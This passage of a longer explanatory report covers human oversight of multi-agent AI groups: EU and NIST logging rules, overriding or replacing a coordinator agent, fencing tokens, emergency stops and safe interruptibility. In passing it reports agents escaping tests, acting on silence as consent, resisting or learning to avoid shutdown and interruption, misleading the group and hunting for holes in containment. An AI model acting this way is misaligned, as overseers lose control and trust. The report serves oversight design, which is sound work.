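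None of these signs proves lock-in, because the tasks may have become harder, or the other agents may have expected to do worse than B. The influence measures also raise the possibility that the others mostly follow E, in which case the fall in output may be due to E's decisions, and replacing B would change little. E has no term to end, so the group could be locked in to E without the election record showing it. People therefore need to compare the record of the role with the measures of influence.

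### What law and standards require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has logging and oversight rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A group of agents that programs an online shop would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance on 19 May 2026 to help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

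The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

From then on, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act prescribes particular log entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The entries include the times of each use and the people who checked the results.

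Article 14 covers human oversight, including people's ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act mentions "traceability" once and that the Act never defines it. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. Authorities will be able to request a provider's logs, but only those under the provider's control. If several companies run the agents in a group, there may be no provider that can supply the whole delegation tree.

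A log can satisfy the recording duty and still be of little use for oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log must also show what kind of event each entry describes and how the entries relate. A list of the ten assignments without the "part of" column might satisfy Article 12, but it would not show that A added the test orders because of E. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise lists transparency across chains of actions by several parties as a problem specific to agents.

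*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. The plan creates no duties. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April, including on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later deny an action that the records attribute to them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace each action to the agent that took it, and ultimately to the person who gave the agent its permissions.

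### Roles that agents give themselves

Neither Article 12 of the AI Act nor the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* mentions roles that agents assign themselves. The Commission's document treats agents as ordinary AI systems under the Act and calls the Commission's thinking on them preliminary. The Act may still cover some changes of coordinator indirectly. The logs that Article 12 requires must help identify "substantial modifications", which include unplanned changes that affect whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. A coordinator that emerged unexpectedly might count as such a change, but an election the provider had planned for and assessed probably would not.

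The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing the problem. According to Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, it requires companies to evaluate models for collusion and miscoordination. But this requirement applies to the companies that develop the most capable models, not to the operators of a particular group of agents.

NIST's approach would help establish which agent sent a message, a problem on the July message board. But it follows permissions that people have granted, and nobody granted E the right to direct the others. Each of the six agents could have a verified identity and act within its permissions, and the logs could trace every action to a responsible person. The logs still wouldn't show that E was in charge unless they also recorded who assigned each agent's work.

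## How people can overrule or replace a coordinator

Once people know which agent the others follow, they can decide whether to leave it in charge. An override is a decision by an authorised person to replace or stop a coordinator, or to reverse its actions, regardless of the agents' own rules. It may cancel a single order or shut down the whole group.

### The steps of an override

Suppose B still coordinates the six agents that are adding refunds to the online shop, and the person responsible for them wants A to take over. A sensible order is:

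1. Stop new assignments. The software that carries the agents' messages blocks any further assignment from B, while the others continue with the jobs they have.
2. Withdraw B's permissions. B loses its control of the task list and its access to the payment company's test account. B has seen the password for that account, so somebody has to change it.
3. Install a successor, or none if the group can manage without a coordinator.
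4. Pass on the records. A receives the plan, the open tasks, the reasons for earlier decisions and the new password.
5. Tell the other agents that A is in charge and will confirm or cancel B's open orders.
6. Check what B has already delegated, including jobs that other agents passed on.

If the new coordinator took over before the old one lost its permissions, the group would briefly have two coordinators. If the old coordinator learned of its removal before losing its permissions, it could send a last batch of orders or change its notes.

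The last step is easy to forget. Suppose the person instead removes E, the agent the others actually follow. E's order to connect to the payment company led to further jobs for F and A, and blocking E stops none of this work. The "part of" column in the log links E's order to the other two jobs, so the person can review all three. Cancelling everything would be quicker but wasteful, since the fake payment server F built for testing is useful whoever ordered it.

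The software has to carry out these steps without needing consent from B or the other agents. The other agents may prefer to keep B, and B may refuse a request to step down. In Claude Code, for example, a teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down.

### Fencing tokens

A coordinator's orders can arrive after it has been removed. It may have started a long reasoning step before its removal and act on the result afterwards. Withdrawing its permissions may not prevent this if it stays in the group as an ordinary worker and can still write to the database.

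A fencing token is a number that rises each time the role changes hands. The coordinator attaches its number to every order, and a shared resource such as a database rejects any order with a lower number than the highest it has seen:

1. B becomes coordinator with number 7 and starts working out how to reorganise the price table.
2. A person replaces B with A, which gets number 8.
3. A sends the database an order with number 8. The database carries it out and records 8 as the highest number so far.
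4. B finishes its reasoning and sends an order to delete the old price table, with number 7.
5. The database rejects B's order because 7 is lower than 8.

Hazelcast, whose software lets computers share data, documents the same protection for ordinary programs. If a program freezes, loses its exclusive right to a resource and resumes after another has taken over, the resource rejects its late write because its fencing token has an older number. Without these numbers, both programs would use the resource at once, which Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* calls "split-brain". Raft's term numbers are similar, but the machines check one another, whereas the database itself checks fencing tokens, so the protection doesn't depend on how the agents behave.

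If B's order had arrived between steps 2 and 3, the database would have accepted it, because 7 was still the highest number it had received. The person can prevent this by sending the new number to every shared resource before A starts work. The software also has to assign the numbers, since a coordinator that chose its own could pick 9.

Fencing tokens protect only resources that check them, so an email to a customer goes out even if its number is out of date. B's orders can also take effect through other agents. If B told C yesterday to delete the table, C might do it today with its own permissions. To prevent this, the software could attach B's number to the job and to everything that follows from it, but that would also block B's good assignments until A reissued them under number 8.

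### Why a commitment period should not bind people

A commitment period stops agents from replacing their coordinator every time a noisy score changes. A person who steps in occasionally doesn't cause that problem, so there is little to gain from making the person wait until the period ends.

Leaving a bad coordinator in place until its commitment period ends can lose a lot of work. In the first section's example, B proved to be a bad coordinator with eight rounds of its period left, and the group would have finished 32 more pieces of work under B in those rounds. If a person needed two rounds to notice and then installed A, the group would finish 8 pieces under B and 60 under A, and lose five in the change, for a total of 63, nearly twice as many. Waiting may also do more harm than slowing the work. If B is about to delete customer records, no saving on handovers can justify waiting for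 its term to end.

People can cause oscillation too. A manager who changes the coordinator every other round wastes as much work as agents that do the same. The software could show the manager how much work the change would likely waste and prompt for a reason, but it shouldn't block the change.

An override system needs to verify who is giving the order. On the July message board, any agent could post under any name, so an override sent through such a channel would be easy to fake. People need a separate channel that the agents cannot write to. A designer might also let any one of several people stop the group but require two of them to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

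### From a single veto to a full stop

Replacing the coordinator is only one of the options:

| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Veto single orders | a person's time for every order | some bad orders get through |
| Hold an early recall vote | one review, and a handover if the incumbent loses | the agents keep the incumbent |
| Force the role to rotate | one handover | the next agent is no better |
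| Put a person in the role | a lot of a person's time, and slower work | the person becomes a bottleneck |
| Stop the whole group | all work until the restart | half-finished actions |

A veto works best when a coordinator makes only occasional mistakes. Suppose a coordinator gives 20 orders per round, two of them bad. If a person needs two minutes to check each order, checking takes 40 minutes per round. If the person spots 80 percent of the bad orders, about four still get through in ten rounds. When mistakes are this frequent, it is probably better to replace the coordinator.

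An early recall makes sense when the person has doubts about B but the agents know the work better. It is a poor choice when the person is already sure that B should go, because incumbents often won in the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues. Forced rotation guarantees that B leaves, but if two of the other five agents are also bad coordinators, a random successor has a 40 percent chance of being one of them.

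People may need to shut down the whole group, because removing the coordinator doesn't always stop it. Morris (2026), who researches group behaviour, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that swarms are hard to stop because they have no leader to remove. Morris considers the agents of July 2026 more like a tribe, with shared customs and commands they had invented themselves, such as "STOP". On that view, the customs could outlast any leader. The coordinators' runs ended that month, but many ordinary agents stopped with them, so this doesn't show whether the group would have continued without its coordinators.

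Stopping everything can itself do damage. If the agents have sent a customer a refund but not yet recorded it, they may send it again after the restart. An ordinary stop could therefore let short actions finish, and people could use an immediate stop in emergencies.

A person rarely knows for certain that harm is coming. If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* the loss it would cause and *s* the loss from stopping, a stop is worthwhile when

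$$pH > s.$$

With *H* = 500 pieces of work and *s* = 10, a 2 percent chance of harm is enough to break even.

### Keeping what the old coordinator knows

An override often comes without warning, so the old coordinator may not have time to prepare its notes. In the first section's example, poor preparation raised the loss from five pieces of work to 30. People should still replace a dangerous coordinator despite this risk, but they can reduce the loss.

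Unlike a departing employee, a replaced language-model coordinator leaves its whole working history behind as text, if the software saves it. Its successor could read all of it, but if the successor runs on the same model and receives the same history, it may well make the same mistakes, which might defeat the purpose of the override. It would be safer to give the successor the old coordinator's decisions, the reasons for them and the open tasks, and let it search the rest as needed.

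B could also stay on for a few rounds as an adviser that answers questions but cannot give orders. This is less suitable if the person suspects B of misleading the group, because B could keep doing so in its answers. A rehearsal, in which A coordinates for one round while everything is going well, would reveal earlier what is missing from the notes, such as passwords and decisions that only B knows.

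### When the agents choose the same coordinator again

After an override, the agents may elect B again at the next election if their rules allow it. A person could prevent this by excluding B from the role for a set time or by requiring approval of the winner. The exclusion should apply to B's login and saved history as well as its name, or the same agent could return under a different name.

Even then, the others may elect another copy of B's model that works the same way, or keep asking B what to do. Measuring influence would show whether B had really stopped coordinating.

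The agents may be right to re-elect a coordinator that a person removed. If storing prices as decimals causes a failure during A's term, a person might remove A for a decision that B made. Agents that remember B made the decision would have a good reason to bring A back. An exclusion should therefore have an end date, and the person should look at the voters' reasons before extending it.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

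An override can affect how agents behave later. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions bring a reward, so they may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that installing an off switch is easy, but training an agent that does not learn to avoid its use is hard. Orseau and Armstrong had defined this property, called safe interruptibility, for a single agent in 2016.

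When there are several agents, one can learn from how people interrupt another. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front of Bob's. Both cars earn a reward for arriving quickly and lose some of it for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam still has full control of his own car, yet he cannot safely slow down when there is snow on the road.

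Similarly, if people tend to replace a coordinator soon after it reports a problem, agents trained on records of those replacements might learn not to report problems.

El Mhamdi and colleagues set two conditions for a group. Despite the interruptions, the agents must keep trying every action in every situation. And what they learn from a given action must not depend on how often interruptions take effect:

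$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s, a, \theta) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s, a).$$

Here *Q* stands for the agents' estimates of the reward each action brings, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, and θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect.

Agents that can see everyone's actions can meet both conditions with Q-learning, a common learning method. They link each result to what all the agents did, so it doesn't matter whether an agent chose its action or a person stepped in.

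Agents that see only their own actions fail. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions make the first agent choose 0 and the second choose 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random with probability ε. When the first agent chooses 0, its chance of earning a point is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta).$$

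With ε = 20 percent, that is 10 percent without interruptions and 5 percent at θ = 0.5. The first agent cannot see why it earns fewer points, so it learns to rate 0 as a worse choice than it is.

The remedy is to signal after every step whether a person interrupted any agent, and to have all the agents ignore the interrupted steps when they learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works, but it discards a lot of experience in large groups. If each of *m* agents is independently interrupted with probability θ in each step, the agents can learn from only (1 − θ)<sup>*m*</sup> of the steps. At θ = 5 percent, ten agents can use 60 percent of the steps, but 50 agents can use only 8 percent.

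The proofs assume that agents see the whole situation and store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, the technology behind language models, to future work. A language-model agent can also adapt without training, for example by writing in its notes what made a person intervene last time. Ignoring a step during training would not delete that note.

### Steering robot swarms

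Research on robot swarms gives some idea of how closely a person should direct a group. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists several common methods of control: sending a command to all the robots, selecting a subgroup, adjusting settings, and controlling designated leaders. Most of this research assumes that people can program the robots or send them commands. An override relies on the same assumption, which fails if agents coordinate through a channel nobody knows about.

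*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) classifies controlling leaders as direct influence, and changing the distance between robots or placing virtual beacons as indirect influence. Direct control through leaders can become cumbersome as a swarm grows, according to *Human-guided Swarms* (2024).

Close control can also make a swarm perform worse. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) cites simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms did better than people controlling the robots' individual actions. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews research suggesting that this depends on the environment. Autonomous swarms foraged best in simple environments, but in complex ones swarms did best when an operator selected subgroups. Selection generally worked better than beacons, which influence all robots within a set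 range, although beacons became more useful in larger swarms because they needed less input.

A person who takes over from a coordinator might therefore do better to set goals and limits than to assign every job. The foraging results are not evidence against emergency stops, because they concern task performance rather than the prevention of rare disasters.

A hierarchy can reduce how much a human operator has to read. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, simulated 25 robots that watched for events in an area 100 metres square. In the decentralised version, every robot observing an event reported to the operator. In the hierarchical version, robots formed trees, and only the robot at the top of each tree reported. In a hybrid version, robots formed a tree only where enough events occurred close together. The median time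 an event waited for a robot was 42.1 seconds in the decentralised version, 34.0 in the hierarchical one and 26.4 in the hybrid.

The hybrid also reduced the number of messages to the operator by 23.1 percent. But an operator who hears only from the top robot depends on its summary. If that robot is working badly, the summary may leave out the reason to overrule it.

### What companies say about stopping agents

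On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any agent to which a model delegates work must operate under safety limits at least as strict as the model's own and must honour shutdown instructions. This delegation rule matters for coordinators because stopping one does not stop its workers. But someone still has to get the shutdown instruction to every worker, and a group may include models from companies with other rules.

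Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it came out. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027.

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out seven rules in October for companies that run AI models, including an emergency brake. Nadella also proposed tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and the disclosure of security failures, according to Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*. A brake outside the model is more dependable than a rule the model learns in training, because the learned rule fails if the training did not work.

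### Whether people can keep up

An override is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and large groups of agents may work too fast for that. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the July incident and still had to leave most of the reading to AI. But they were reconstructing a week of events, and a person needs to understand much less to press a stop button.

Slow reading was only part of the problem in that case, because people had warning signs about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's teams had already seen agents escape from their tests and do other unexpected things, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

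Automatic triggers can react faster than people. For example, a program could pause a coordinator that sends more than 50 assignments in an hour, or an agent that contacts an unknown address. But such triggers can also produce many false alarms. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day and the trigger misfires on one in 1,000, it produces ten false alarms a day. If a real problem occurs once in 100 days, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and people will soon stop checking the alarms closely. Such a trigger should therefore pause as little as possible, perhaps only the suspicious action.

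Capable agents may also find ways around a fixed limit. Cotra, who helped investigate the July incident, told Axios that relying only on better-secured test environments was a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives would look for new holes.

With a pause by default, a risky action waits until a person approves it, so a slow reply delays the work but doesn't let a dangerous action through. By contrast, on the July board, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent. If three of 200 daily actions need approval and each waits half an hour, the total delay is an hour and a half, and the agents can do other jobs in the meantime. If 100 need approval, the person will probably start approving them without reading. A designer therefore has to keep the list of risky actions short, at the risk of leaving out one that belongs on it.

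Smaller groups are easier to supervise. If each agent needs a decision from a person every *t* minutes and each decision takes *d* minutes, one person can handle at most *t*/*d* agents. For a three-minute decision every 30 minutes, the limit is ten. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 agents on the July board would have needed 120 supervisors. But OpenAI had set those agents up to work alone, and they formed a large group anyway, so a limit on group size works only if the agents cannot contact other groups.
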